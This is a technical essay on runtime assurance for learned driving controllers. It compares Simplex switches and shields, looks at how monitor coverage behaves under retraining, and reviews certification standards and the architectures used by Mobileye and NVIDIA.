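*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. The researchers saved five versions of a network as it learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios with different routes and traffic. A separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The researchers replayed every run that ended in a crash, with emergency braking available for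 the last two seconds. The monitor's coverage is the share of these crashes that it prevented.

In the lightest traffic, the first version crashed 0.95 times per kilometre without the monitor, and the fifth crashed 0.29 times. Coverage fell from 76% to 57% between those versions. With the monitor on, the fifth version was safer than the first but not safer than the second. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more when both ran with it.

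A better learned driver can make the car less safe. Suppose, for example, that a monitor prevents 90% of crashes into the car ahead but only 10% of crashes with crossing traffic. Without the monitor, the driver would cause 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second over some distance. The monitor leaves 8 + 18 = 26 crashes, so its coverage is 74%. After more training, the driver alone would cause 10 of the first kind and 30 of the second. That is 60% fewer in total, but the monitor now leaves 1 + 27 = 28 crashes.

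Engineers might hope to avoid testing the whole car by measuring two rates separately and multiplying them:

crash rate = rate of dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

The formula is correct if both figures come from the same version of the driver. In the example, combining the new driver's 40 dangerous situations with the old coverage of 74% would predict only about 10 crashes. Terrosi and colleagues made the same calculation with their data, averaged over all traffic levels. Using the second version's coverage for the fifth version gave 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the measured rate of 0.174. They conclude that engineers have to assess the driver and the monitor together after every change to the driver.

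The simulated car drove far worse than any car on the road, and all five versions came from one training run, so the experiment does not show how common this effect is. The replays also left out crashes that the monitor might cause, for example by braking for no reason in front of another car.

The network in this study was trained without the monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on its alerts would reduce coverage further. Neural Simplex and the intervention penalties in the docking experiments both train a network to avoid what the monitor detects. If the monitor consistently misses some kind of mistake, this training does not teach the network to avoid it.

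## What has to be proved for each design

Certification is a decision by an outside authority that a system meets a set of criteria. A driving network fits such criteria badly. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that aviation software must do what its requirements say and nothing else, and that engineers cannot trace anything in a network's source code back to a requirement. The usual argument for a Simplex switch is that it spares the network this examination. The argument has five premises:

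1. Only the monitor, the decision logic and the backup controller need proof.
2. The proof stays valid when engineers retrain the learned driver.
3. The backup controller is safe from every state in which it can take over.
4. The monitor's inputs are correct.
5. Every computation finishes on time.

If all five premises hold, the induction proof for the switch holds whatever the network does. A shield relies on most of the same premises. The two designs differ mainly in the backup controller and the computation required in each cycle.

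### Whether the safeguard is simpler than the network

Proving the safeguard instead of the network helps only if the safeguard is easier to prove. Cofer warns that engineers may not be able to define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component. A monitor that had to assess whether the car was driving well would need to interpret the street about as accurately as the network does.

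However, a monitor can solve a narrower problem. Cofer's example is a self-taxiing aircraft steered by a network that uses camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance, one from GPS velocity, one by detecting the painted line and one from measured acceleration. A selector picks the most trustworthy estimate, and a contingency manager then sets the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The engineers generated both the selector and the manager from formal specifications, together with proofs of correctness. They also deliberately trained the network badly, for example on morning images only, and ran it in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, although the demonstration consists of individual runs and gives no failure rates.

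This approach suits a taxiway because the centreline is painted on the ground and stored in a database. A street also has pedestrians, and no database records where they are. For a car, the premise is plausible if the monitor only has to detect anything solid within the stopping distance, but much weaker if it has to predict whether a cyclist will turn left.

Hobbs and colleagues raise a related objection by asking "who checks the checker?" If a second monitor checks the first, it needs a third to check it, and so on. Advocates of Simplex avoid this regress by keeping the switching logic and the backup manoeuvre simple enough to verify directly. Engineers can also divide the proof into contracts, each of which guarantees a property of one component's output if its input meets an assumption. In the braking example, the sensor's contract might guarantee the measured gap to within half a metre.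 The monitor's contract assumes that accuracy and guarantees that the backup controller takes over with enough road left to stop. The backup controller's contract assumes that distance and guarantees a stop. Different teams can verify the three contracts separately, but if any assumption is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the car will stop in time.

Even a complete chain of proofs establishes only the property someone specified. In Tsai and Hariri's highway experiment, the Simplex switch and the projection shield detected none of the faults that made a mission impossible, while the mission monitor detected 59% of them.

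### Whether the proof survives retraining

The induction proof allows for any command, so it holds for every version of the network. Cofer describes this as a central aim of run-time monitoring for unmanned aircraft, so that the maker could keep developing the complex function after certification without having the whole vehicle recertified.

The objection is that the safety case for a real car also contains measurements, which can depend on the network. Terrosi and colleagues found from crash rates that a monitor can catch a smaller share of a better driver's mistakes. Thresholds that engineers set by testing can depend on the network too. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) stress in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that such a threshold is evidence about the system as tested, never a formal guarantee. A change in the data the system meets can invalidate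 the threshold even if the car has not yet done anything unsafe.

Zheng and colleagues propose recording which assumptions each safety claim depends on, so that engineers need to recheck only the claims an update affects. If a retrained network still issues acceleration commands in the same format and at the same rate, the proof about the backup controller's stopping distance still holds, but engineers would have to measure the whole car's crash rate again. The same is true for a shield that checks finished commands, so the switch has no advantage over it in this respect.

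### Stopping in a live motorway lane

In the braking example, the backup controller stops the car, and in the proof a stationary car counts as safe for ever. This holds for the obstacle ahead but not for traffic behind. Suppose a driver on a motorway approaches the stopped car from behind at 30 m/s, reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs 105 m to stop. If a bend or heavy spray hides the car until it is 80 m away, the driver hits it at 17 m/s (62 km/h).

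Once the model includes traffic from behind, the safe set no longer includes being stopped in the lane. The third premise then fails for every state from which the backup controller would stop there, even if it avoids the obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues specify that a ground vehicle should come to rest in a safe location, but finding one is difficult.

A backup controller that drives to a better stopping place, such as the hard shoulder, has to steer, locate the lanes and find gaps in traffic, so it loses much of the simplicity that made it easy to verify. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and return control quickly, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the task. On a motorway, the backup has to be close to a reversionary controller, at least until the car reaches the shoulder.

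There was a similar difficulty with Cofer's taxiing aircraft, because an aircraft that halts on a runway is itself a hazard. The slow command is a compromise that shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty. For the car in the braking example, slowing from 30 to 20 m/s reduces the stopping distance from 75 m to 33.3 m, and a follower who fails to react closes in at only 10 m/s. But slowing down works only if the problem is uncertainty. If a lorry is blocking the lane, the car still has to stop or steer around it.

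Engineers can also provide several backup manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe an air collision avoidance system that considers nine. They also describe a common rule for such systems, which is to wait until only one manoeuvre is still available before using it. Each added manoeuvre makes the decision logic harder to get right, especially when avoiding one hazard means approaching another. In some situations, the backup should not take over at all. The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic pull-up during landing or aerial refuelling. A car would need its own list of such situations, with level crossings probably among the most important.

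A shield has the same problem if its safe set also assumes that a stationary car is safe. But a shield can limit the speed while leaving the learned driver free to steer for the shoulder, which a full switch to a braking controller prevents. Either design can use Pek and Althoff's answer that traffic law makes the following driver responsible.

### An obstacle that the car has not detected

If the sensors miss a lorry 30 m ahead and report an empty road, both the Simplex switch and the shield let the learned driver accelerate, because their calculations are correct for an empty road. Zheng and colleagues describe the same failure when a pedestrian is missing from the car's internal representation of the scene. Everything computed from that representation can be formally correct but wrong about the actual street.

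Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, surveyed fatal crashes under automated control and found four with suitable public investigation reports. In three, the car did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier). In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Bansal and colleagues caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

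One design applies the Simplex idea to perception. A neural network detects objects, and a conventional detector runs alongside it using lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. If the conventional detector finds an obstacle in the car's path that the network missed, the safety layer brakes the car to a stop.

To make the detector provable, Bansal and colleagues reduced its task to finding a line on the road that the car must not cross. The detector does not classify obstacles, because the car can avoid a collision without knowing what the obstacle is. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. The detector can ignore anything completely hidden behind an obstacle it has already detected. It can also underestimate distances, since this makes the car slower but no less safe. Any overestimate, however, needs a strict upper bound.

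The detector is Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm. A lidar sends out a vertical column of beams, and the lowest must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. Working upwards, the algorithm calculates the slope between each pair of neighbouring hits. On flat ground the slope is zero, and a change of more than 10° marks an obstacle.

The proof for an upright obstacle on flat ground is short. If two beams hit the obstacle, the slope from the last ground hit to the first obstacle hit is θ, and the slope between the two obstacle hits is 90°. The slope changes by θ and then by 90° − θ. One of these changes is at least 45°, so the algorithm always detects the obstacle. If only one beam hits, θ must exceed 10° for the algorithm to detect the obstacle. This means the beam must strike at least 18 cm above the ground when the last ground hit is one metre in front of the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues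 extend the analysis to leaning and raised obstacles, sloping ground and measurement noise.

For each distance, the result is a height above which an obstacle is certain to be detected. Together with the car's braking ability, this gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop for an obstacle of that height. The detector also needs little computation, taking 40 milliseconds on one processor core for a scan of 169,600 points.

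The proof does not hold in some ordinary weather, because it requires every lidar beam that hits a solid surface to return. Dust, smoke, rain and fog can prevent this, as can very transparent or absorbent materials. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. Their example sensor has a range of 75 m in clear air, just enough to stop from 30 m/s in the braking example if processing takes no time. In haze the range falls to 7.5 m, enough to stop from 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). In dense fog it falls to 75 cm, and the proof no longer applies because the sensor's lowest beam meets the ground 6.7 m away. The proof also excludes some narrow objects, since an obstacle 75 m away must be almost 18 cm wide to be certain of being hit by a beam.

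### Letting the safeguard use the network's output

Perception Simplex brakes for any obstacle that seems close enough, because its detector does not locate lanes. The network does, but safety engineers normally keep unverified outputs out of the safety layer. In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues worked out when the safety layer may use such outputs.

The analysis represents the driving software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can spread to the second. The safety layer guards against faults in the network's obstacle detection. It may use another output, such as lane detection, if no path of arrows connects that output with obstacle detection in either direction. It may not use anything that obstacle detection depends on, because one fault could then disable both obstacle detection and the safety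 layer. Using outputs that depend on obstacle detection would create a loop, which the analysis does not cover.

Under these conditions the original guarantee survives: if obstacle detection is the only function that fails, the car still avoids the collision. The price appears when lane detection fails as well. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes unsafe driving directly, f₂ the same for the obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe driving is then

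- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

With f₁ = 0.3, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 30%, 58% and 86%. For example, the network might fail to detect a stopped lorry and also draw the lane marking in the wrong place. Perception Simplex would brake, while Synergistic Simplex would place the lorry in the next lane and only release the throttle.

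The paper replies that the guarantee never covered this double failure and that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway. Both points are true, but the graph shows only which function feeds which, so it omits shared causes of failure. Lane and obstacle detection can work from the same images, and low sun or a dirty lens could disrupt both at once. The proof doesn't estimate how often that happens, which a certifier would want to know.

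Synergistic Simplex also sends information from the safety layer back to the planner. When the safety layer rejects a command, it reports which constraint the command broke and requests a new command. It overrides the planner only if the new command is also unsafe. The proof requires a sound check and an override that is safe from every state the car can reach, so it also relies on the third premise of the switching argument.

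The researchers tested the use of lane information in the CARLA simulator with parked obstacles. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each figure in the table is out of ten runs.

| Configuration | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
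| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Neither safeguard completed a route with the obstacle in the car's own lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. The researchers tested the request for a new command in a different simulator, nuPlan, where the planner got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when it began a lane change before reaching the braking zone. No experiment combined the two directions.

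These are promising answers to the fourth premise for one kind of fault. The guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. It also holds for obstacles that move away from the car, but not for a pedestrian who steps into its path. A shield could use the same detector, so better perception strengthens both designs equally.

### Finishing on time

When the monitor in a Simplex switch misses its deadline, the decision logic can send the backup command, which is already available. The proof then depends on the backup controller and a timer, both of which can be very simple.

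The default does not help if the information is old. In the CARLA experiment the lidar scanned twice a second, so a new obstacle could go unscanned for half a second. With another 40 milliseconds for the detector, a car at 20 m/s would travel 10.8 m before the safety layer could react. Bansal and colleagues assume that data moves between components without loss or delay, and leave proving this to other work.

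A switch can also be slow to compute. In the experiment by Tsai and Hariri, the Simplex safeguard took 12.2 milliseconds per step, the projection method 9.6 and the mission monitor 0.08. All three ran in a Python test program, so the figures are better evidence about these implementations than about the designs.

### What a shield has to prove instead

A barrier-function shield can do without a backup controller if its barrier function has two properties, which Hobbs and colleagues state as conditions for the proof:

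- If every command satisfies the barrier constraint, the car never leaves the safe set.
- From every state in the safe set, at least one command within the limits of the actuators satisfies the constraint.

Both hold in the braking example while the brakes deliver exactly 6 m/s². Suppose the road may slope, changing the car's acceleration by as much as 0.5 m/s² in either direction. Downhill, full braking slows the car at only 5.5 m/s², so at the edge of the old safe set no command can keep the margin from shrinking. The barrier function d − v²/12 is no longer valid, and engineers have to replace it with d − v²/11. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance rises from 33.3 to 36.4 m. If a disturbance enters the equations linearly and stays within a set with a finite number of corners, the shield only has to enforce the constraint at each corner. In this example, the corners are the steepest climb and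 the steepest descent.

Several barrier functions can each be valid and still conflict. At 20 m/s and a gap of 35.5 m, the 10% rule requires braking of at least 5.3 m/s². If a second constraint limits braking to 4 m/s² to protect a car close behind, the shield's optimisation problem has no solution. Engineers have to prove that some command satisfies all the constraints at once in every state the car can reach. If they cannot, they may relax a constraint and give up its guarantee, or add a backup controller. That controller must be safe from every state in which the optimisation can fail, which is the third premise of the switching argument.

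The shield also has to compute its command before the cycle ends. Jäger and colleagues point out that this is manageable when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, because the shield then solves a quadratic program. Otherwise the problem can be nonconvex, and a solver may return a poor answer or take an unpredictable amount of time. In the simplest steering model, a car turns at a rate of v·tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the distance between the axles. This is nonlinear in δ, but it becomes linear if the shield chooses the curvature tan(δ)/L and then converts it to an angle. Realistic tyres make such substitutions harder, so the objection is serious for detailed vehicle models. It is weak for the one-line formula in the braking example.

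Discrete shields do not need a separate safety proof, because the algorithm that derives them from the rule and the model makes them correct by construction. At run time the shield only looks up an answer.

The remaining proofs concern the rule, the model and the synthesis software. In the coarse braking game, a car that brakes from speed 2 advances one or two cells. If a real car on wet leaves could slide three, the table would list unsafe actions as safe. Engineers must therefore show that the model includes every movement the real car can make. However, they don't need to trust the synthesis software. For generated programs in general, Zheng and colleagues recommend checking each output independently instead of proving the generator correct. For a shield, a short program could check that every possible outcome of every permitted action stays in the winning region.

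A shield that always finds a safe command also leaves engineers with no separate driving mode to validate, though they still have to test how the network drives when the shield keeps adjusting its commands. The maker of a Simplex switch has to show that the backup controller drives acceptably in rain, in tunnels and among impatient drivers, and that the car handles each switch to the backup controller and back.

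Zheng and colleagues suggest combining a shield, which would handle single unsafe commands, with a switch, which would take over when an assumption fails or uncertainty becomes too great. This is sensible engineering, but it requires both sets of proofs.

### A ranking of the designs and a robot test

Jäger and colleagues published the most direct comparison of these burdens in October 2026. They assess four approaches by the strength of the guarantee, the conservatism (how much good driving the safeguard prevents), the computation required and the effort needed for certification. The table summarizes their assessment.

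| Approach | Guarantee | Conservatism | Computing cost | Certification effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | Strong while the solver finds an answer in time | Small corrections, but chattering near the edge | Optimisation in every cycle | High: valid barrier functions are hard to find |
| Blending | Hard to establish | May bring in the backup too early | Adjustable | High: the mixture needs its own proof |
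| Online reachability | A new proof in every cycle | Low at first, but overestimates accumulate | High | Deadlines are hard to guarantee |
| Simplex | Strong inside the backup's certified region | Depends on how tightly engineers calculate that region | Low if they calculate it in advance | Mostly the backup's region |

Jäger and colleagues conclude that Simplex suits vehicles with limited computing power and strict deadlines. This is their judgement, based on earlier literature, and they use it to introduce their own Simplex design. They did not build the other three approaches they ranked or measure the work of certifying any of them. Their criticisms of barrier functions apply most strongly to complicated models, and they assume that someone has already managed to certify a backup region for Simplex.

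To enlarge that region, their design uses two backup controllers, one driving at 1 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one returns to the path sooner. The learned main controller keeps control as long as either backup could recover. In simulation, the main controller could stray up to 0.71 m from the path before a backup took over, compared with 0.60 m when only the slower backup was available.

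The physical robot made 81,749 switching decisions, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The researchers have not explained why the slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average. A measured maximum also does not prove an upper limit, which they acknowledge by leaving the formal timing analysis to future work. The robot carried an Intel Core i7 processor, which is far more powerful than many of the microcontrollers in a car.

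The table totals the robot's tests on circular tracks, grouped by how far ahead the monitor checked. In these tests, the robot's limit was one metre from the path.

| Cycles looked ahead | Takeovers by a backup | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

All three violations at ten cycles happened when both backup controllers were available. Jäger and colleagues attribute them to takeovers that went straight to the faster one. Neither backup broke the limit at ten cycles when used on its own. Adding a certified controller therefore made the real robot less safe at that setting, even though the proof covered switching between the two.

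The researchers then gave control to a neural network trained to imitate a human operator on an urban route. They set the monitor to look 12 cycles ahead, a value between one that had failed and one that had worked. In three runs, the backup controllers took over about once per run, for 1.05 s at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. This shows the design can work with a learned driver, but three runs are too few to justify the choice of 12 cycles to a certifier.

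### The obligations side by side

The table lists what engineers have to establish for each design. The shield column covers both barrier functions and discrete shields.

| Subject | Simplex switch | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | The backup controller keeps the car inside it | Some permitted command always keeps the car inside it |
| Substitute command | The backup is safe from every state in which it can take over, including where it finally stops | A safe command exists in every reachable state under all constraints together; otherwise a fallback needs the same proof as a backup |
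| Decision software | The monitor never accepts a command from which the backup cannot recover | The solver or lookup table never outputs an unsafe command |
| Model | It covers the car and traffic for the whole backup manoeuvre | It covers every movement of the car and traffic that could make a permitted command unsafe |
| Perception | No relevant obstacle is missing, and distance errors have a known bound | The same |
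| Timing | The test meets its deadline, or the backup command goes out by default | The solver meets its deadline, or a proven fallback takes over; a discrete shield only has to look up its answer |
| Changes of control | Takeover, return and any change between backups are safe | Nothing further unless the shield has a fallback |
| Retraining | The proof stands, but engineers repeat tests of the whole car | The same |

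## What standards and production vehicles accept

Aviation has had a standard for runtime assurance since 2017, when the standards organisation ASTM International published the first edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. F3269 is meant to help companies show an aviation authority that an unmanned aircraft stays safe even if it contains an unverified function. The first edition described switching to recovery functions, and Hobbs and colleagues call runtime assurance a near-term certification path for autonomous controllers. Car makers work under several broader standards, none of which prescribes a switch or a shield.

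### The aviation standard

The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers aircraft systems in general, although the committee had unmanned aircraft in mind. ASTM's complex function corresponds to the learned driver, and its recovery function corresponds to the backup controller. The safety monitor and the switch work as in Simplex, and an input manager checks the data that the monitor and the recovery function use.

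The safeguard must be as trustworthy as the function it guards would need to be without it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to write the second edition of the standard, give the example of a function so critical that it would need level A, the strictest assurance level. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function then all need level A, while the function itself can remain unverified. The second edition also aims to make upgrades after certification easier and to admit parts from other industries whose makers never produced the evidence that aviation requires, including car components with a long service record.

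Designers also have to calculate where the safeguard works. If each R is the set of conditions in which engineers have assured one recovery function, and each M the set in which they have assured one monitor, the system's coverage is

D = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

and the aircraft may use the system only within D. Applied to the braking example, suppose engineers have assured the backup controller up to 35 m/s, but the monitor detects obstacles only within 75 m. The car needs 75 m to stop from 30 m/s, so D ends at 30 m/s even if nothing causes a delay. On a wet road that halves the available braking, it ends at 21 m/s.

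The ASTM standard requires designers to prevent harmful transients when control switches and to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It only recommends preventing chattering and keeping false alarms at an acceptable rate. The monitor must be able to return control to the learned function, but the standard sets no dwell time or other release condition, and it states that returning control is sometimes undesirable.

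Hobbs and colleagues write that the second edition allows filters other than Simplex, but the published requirements are narrower. The aircraft must receive its command from exactly one source at all times, either the learned function or the recovery function that the monitor has selected, which rules out blending. A projection shield might comply if engineers presented it as a recovery function that the monitor selects whenever a request is unsafe. But the shield needs the learned function's request as input, and a recovery function may accept only assured data. An applicant would have to persuade the authority that a request counts as assured once the input manager has checked it. Each run of corrections would also begin and end with a switch, and designers are supposed to avoid frequent switching.

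The standard does not transfer directly to cars, partly because aviation authorities do not approve cars and partly because some of its assumptions do not hold for driving. For example, the input manager checks whether sensor readings are plausible. ASTM gives the example of a magnetometer, a sensor that measures heading, whose readings must lie between 0 and 360 degrees. Such a check catches a reading of 400 but not a sensor that has missed a lorry, because an empty road is a plausible reading.

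Recovery is also harder on a road than in the air. Nagarajan and colleagues describe one of the standard's worked examples, a cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the safeguard ends the flight before it can reach a populated one. Another example is a learned autopilot backed up first by a recovery function and then by a human pilot who can take the controls. A driverless car has no pilot to take over, and there are usually people around it.

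Even in aviation, following F3269 does not amount to certification. When the committee wrote the second edition, authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions.

### How car standards divide the work

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics and software, covers hazards caused by faults. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers may split one requirement between two independent components. A grade D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM (quality management), which requires no special safety measures.

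The last of these splits suits a learned driver. If the requirement is to avoid hitting anything ahead, the network can stay at QM while the safeguard meets the whole requirement at grade D. Engineers must then show that a fault in the network cannot disable the safeguard. This rule applies to both a switch that replaces the network's command and a shield that corrects it.

ISO 26262 does not cover a network that misses a lorry although nothing in the car is faulty. Other documents cover that case and the vehicle as a whole:

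| Document | Subject | Position on switches and shields |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, because the design is not good enough for the situation | Permits both, but engineers must also look for situations that the safeguard cannot handle |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Permits both as part of the safety argument |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and testing of automated driving systems | Permits both |
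| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives itself: a structured argument with evidence | Permits both, and the developer has to justify the choice |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping | Prescribes how the car must behave, not which safeguard it uses |

The UN regulation comes closest to favouring a backup controller over a projection shield. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. A backup controller can perform this manoeuvre, but a projection shield only adjusts the learned controller's proposed actions, so it would need a separate planner.

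### The doer and the checker

Engineers of automated cars often call the split between a complex driver and a trusted safeguard a doer/checker pattern. The doer plans how the car drives, and the checker blocks anything unsafe. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how a project can lose the benefit of this pattern without noticing. In one flawed scheme, the safety layer intervenes only if the doer reports a fault or stops sending a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is running. A timer can keep sending the heartbeat after most of the software has crashed. Software that passes its own health check can also compute a dangerous path.

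Another mistake is to let the doer overrule a checker that is too cautious. A simple checker keeps a wide buffer around obstacles, so it may block the car from entering an alley only slightly wider than the car. If the doer can overrule the checker whenever the doer rates the path as safe, a malfunctioning doer can overrule it too. Koopman and colleagues conclude that designers have to accept a trade-off, because a checker that permits more is more complicated, and engineers have to build all of it to the high safety grade.

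They recommend a thought experiment in which the doer has complete knowledge of the design and tries to cause as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, it is relevant to safety and needs a high safety grade of its own. The switch and the shield in the braking example both pass within their models, because no request can take the car out of the safe set. The blended steering on DeepNNCar fails because the network always kept at least 80% of the steering command. Synergistic Simplex also fails, because a malicious network could misplace the lane markings. Pek and Althoff's malicious planner was a milder version of the test because it did not search for weaknesses in the safety system.

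Koopman (2019) suggests in *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that a deterministic checker might make planning safe, but expects learned perception to be harder to validate.

### What an industry group preferred

The Autonomous, an industry community that the supplier TTTech Auto started in 2019, set up a working group in 2021 to compare architectures for highly automated driving. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), the group assessed them qualitatively for availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity, and safety in the absence of faults. The architectures it found most suitable all combine a doer, a checker and a fallback that keeps the car under control when the checker rejects the doer's plan. This pattern makes it easier to split requirements under ISO 26262, but the group identified independence between the subsystems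 as a key challenge.

The main alternative is to let three complete driving systems vote. A panellist quoted in TrustMotion's *We need to have redundancy* objected that many driving functions have no single right answer, and that it is better to test a plan against acceptance criteria. For example, one system might plan to stay behind a lorry, another to overtake it and a third to take the next exit. All three plans could be safe, but none would have a majority.

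*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) presents probability models of voting and three other architectures from the group's report, applied to a motorway system that drives without human supervision. Two of the five researchers work for TTTech Auto. In the voting design, the voters accept a plan if at least two of the three systems produce similar ones. If no two plans are similar enough, which can happen even when nothing has failed, the car carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre stored in advance. If two faulty systems produce the same unsafe plan, the voters accept it.

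One of the doer/checker/fallback designs works as follows:

1. The main system sends its planned positions and control commands to a monitoring system and to two identical decision modules.
2. A fallback system runs continuously and sends them its own plan for a minimal-risk manoeuvre.
3. The monitoring system checks both plans against its own model of the surroundings.
4. The decision modules send the main system's commands to the car unless the monitoring system has found them unsafe, in which case they send the fallback's.

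This is a Simplex switch that acts on whole plans. The fallback is meant to bring the car to a controlled stop, and Drago and colleagues' models include no recovery afterwards.

The certification argument for a textbook Simplex switch assumes that engineers can prove the monitor and the backup controller correct. In this design, Drago and colleagues class only the decision modules as simple enough to verify fully. The monitoring system and the fallback are complex, and the model allows the monitoring system to approve an unsafe plan or reject a safe one. Safety therefore depends partly on how rarely the main system and the monitoring system fail at the same time, so the models include shared causes that can disable two or three complex systems at once.

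A fallback that can only stop the vehicle also makes it less useful as a taxi or lorry. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reports that existing safeguards of this kind cannot make a car safe enough without making it much less able to continue its journey. The paper proposes an arbiter that selects among several driving systems. In its numerical case studies, a car with this arbiter was at least as safe as with the alternatives and could drive itself more of the time.

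### Mobileye's Guardian

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses a second complete driving system as its fallback. Its summary of a 2024 lecture by its chief executive and chief technology officer describes this arrangement, called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary plans a trajectory, and the Guardian checks whether it is safe and feasible. If the Guardian finds a problem, it can prompt a switch to the Fallback's trajectory.

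Mobileye presents its Primary-Guardian-Fallback design as an extension of majority voting to questions with more than two answers. Its two-answer example is whether to brake, with the camera as Primary, radar as Guardian and lidar as Fallback. If the radar agrees with the camera, those two form a majority. If it disagrees, the system follows the lidar, which must form a majority with one of them. The same procedure works for the shape of a lane, where three systems could give three different answers.

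The arrangement tolerates one wrong answer but not two. If each system is wrong in one situation in a thousand, independently of the others, at least two are wrong in about three situations in a million. But if heavy spray misled both the camera and the lidar in one situation in 10,000, that alone would cause 100 failures in a million. Claiming the benefit therefore requires evidence that the systems rarely fail together, which is the same difficulty that The Autonomous identified.

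Primary-Guardian-Fallback is a switch, because the Fallback's trajectory entirely replaces the Primary's. The Fallback is the same general kind of self-driving system as the Primary, not a simpler controller with a proof, so the design is not strictly a Simplex switch. The lecture summary does not specify what the Guardian calculates, whether it also checks the Fallback's trajectory, or when control returns to the Primary. If the Guardian selected a trajectory afresh in every cycle, the switch would be unlatched, and the car could alternate between two plans.

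Mobileye's safety goals do not require such a proof either. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires that the system go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and that it eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company open about which risks it considers unreasonable. The paper adds the second condition because human statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, and because people also expect a driver not to be reckless. The first condition concerns failure rates, so showing that a system meets it would require evidence from driving or simulation as well as from the architecture.

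### NVIDIA's two stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which runs two driving systems in parallel. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, NVIDIA's vice president of automotive, describes them as an end-to-end learned system and a classical safety stack that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. According to another NVIDIA post, the learned system does the core driving and the classical stack adds "safety guardrails".

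The company's descriptions do not explain how the car decides between the two. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) cites Sarah Tariq, a vice president at NVIDIA, as saying that the car picks the safer and more comfortable of two paths, which is usually the learned system's. This second-hand report of a demonstration is weak evidence about the production software.

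If the account is accurate, DRIVE AV is closer to a switch than to a shield. The car follows either the learned path or the classical path in full, rather than the learned path with the smallest correction needed for safety. The evaluator could also reject a safe learned path because the classical one is more comfortable, whereas a shield leaves safe requests alone. But "guardrails" could also describe a classical stack that only limits the learned system's speed or steering, and that would be a shield.

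If the evaluator discards every unsafe path before comparing comfort, comfort cannot compromise safety. If it adds safety and comfort into one score, it could choose a smoother path despite a slightly higher risk of collision. NVIDIA's descriptions do not specify which method the evaluator uses, how long the classical stack keeps control, or what happens if both paths are unsafe.

Kani lists several certificates and assessments, which cover different things:

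- The testing company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's engineering processes for cybersecurity.
- The operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ISO 26262 at grade D.
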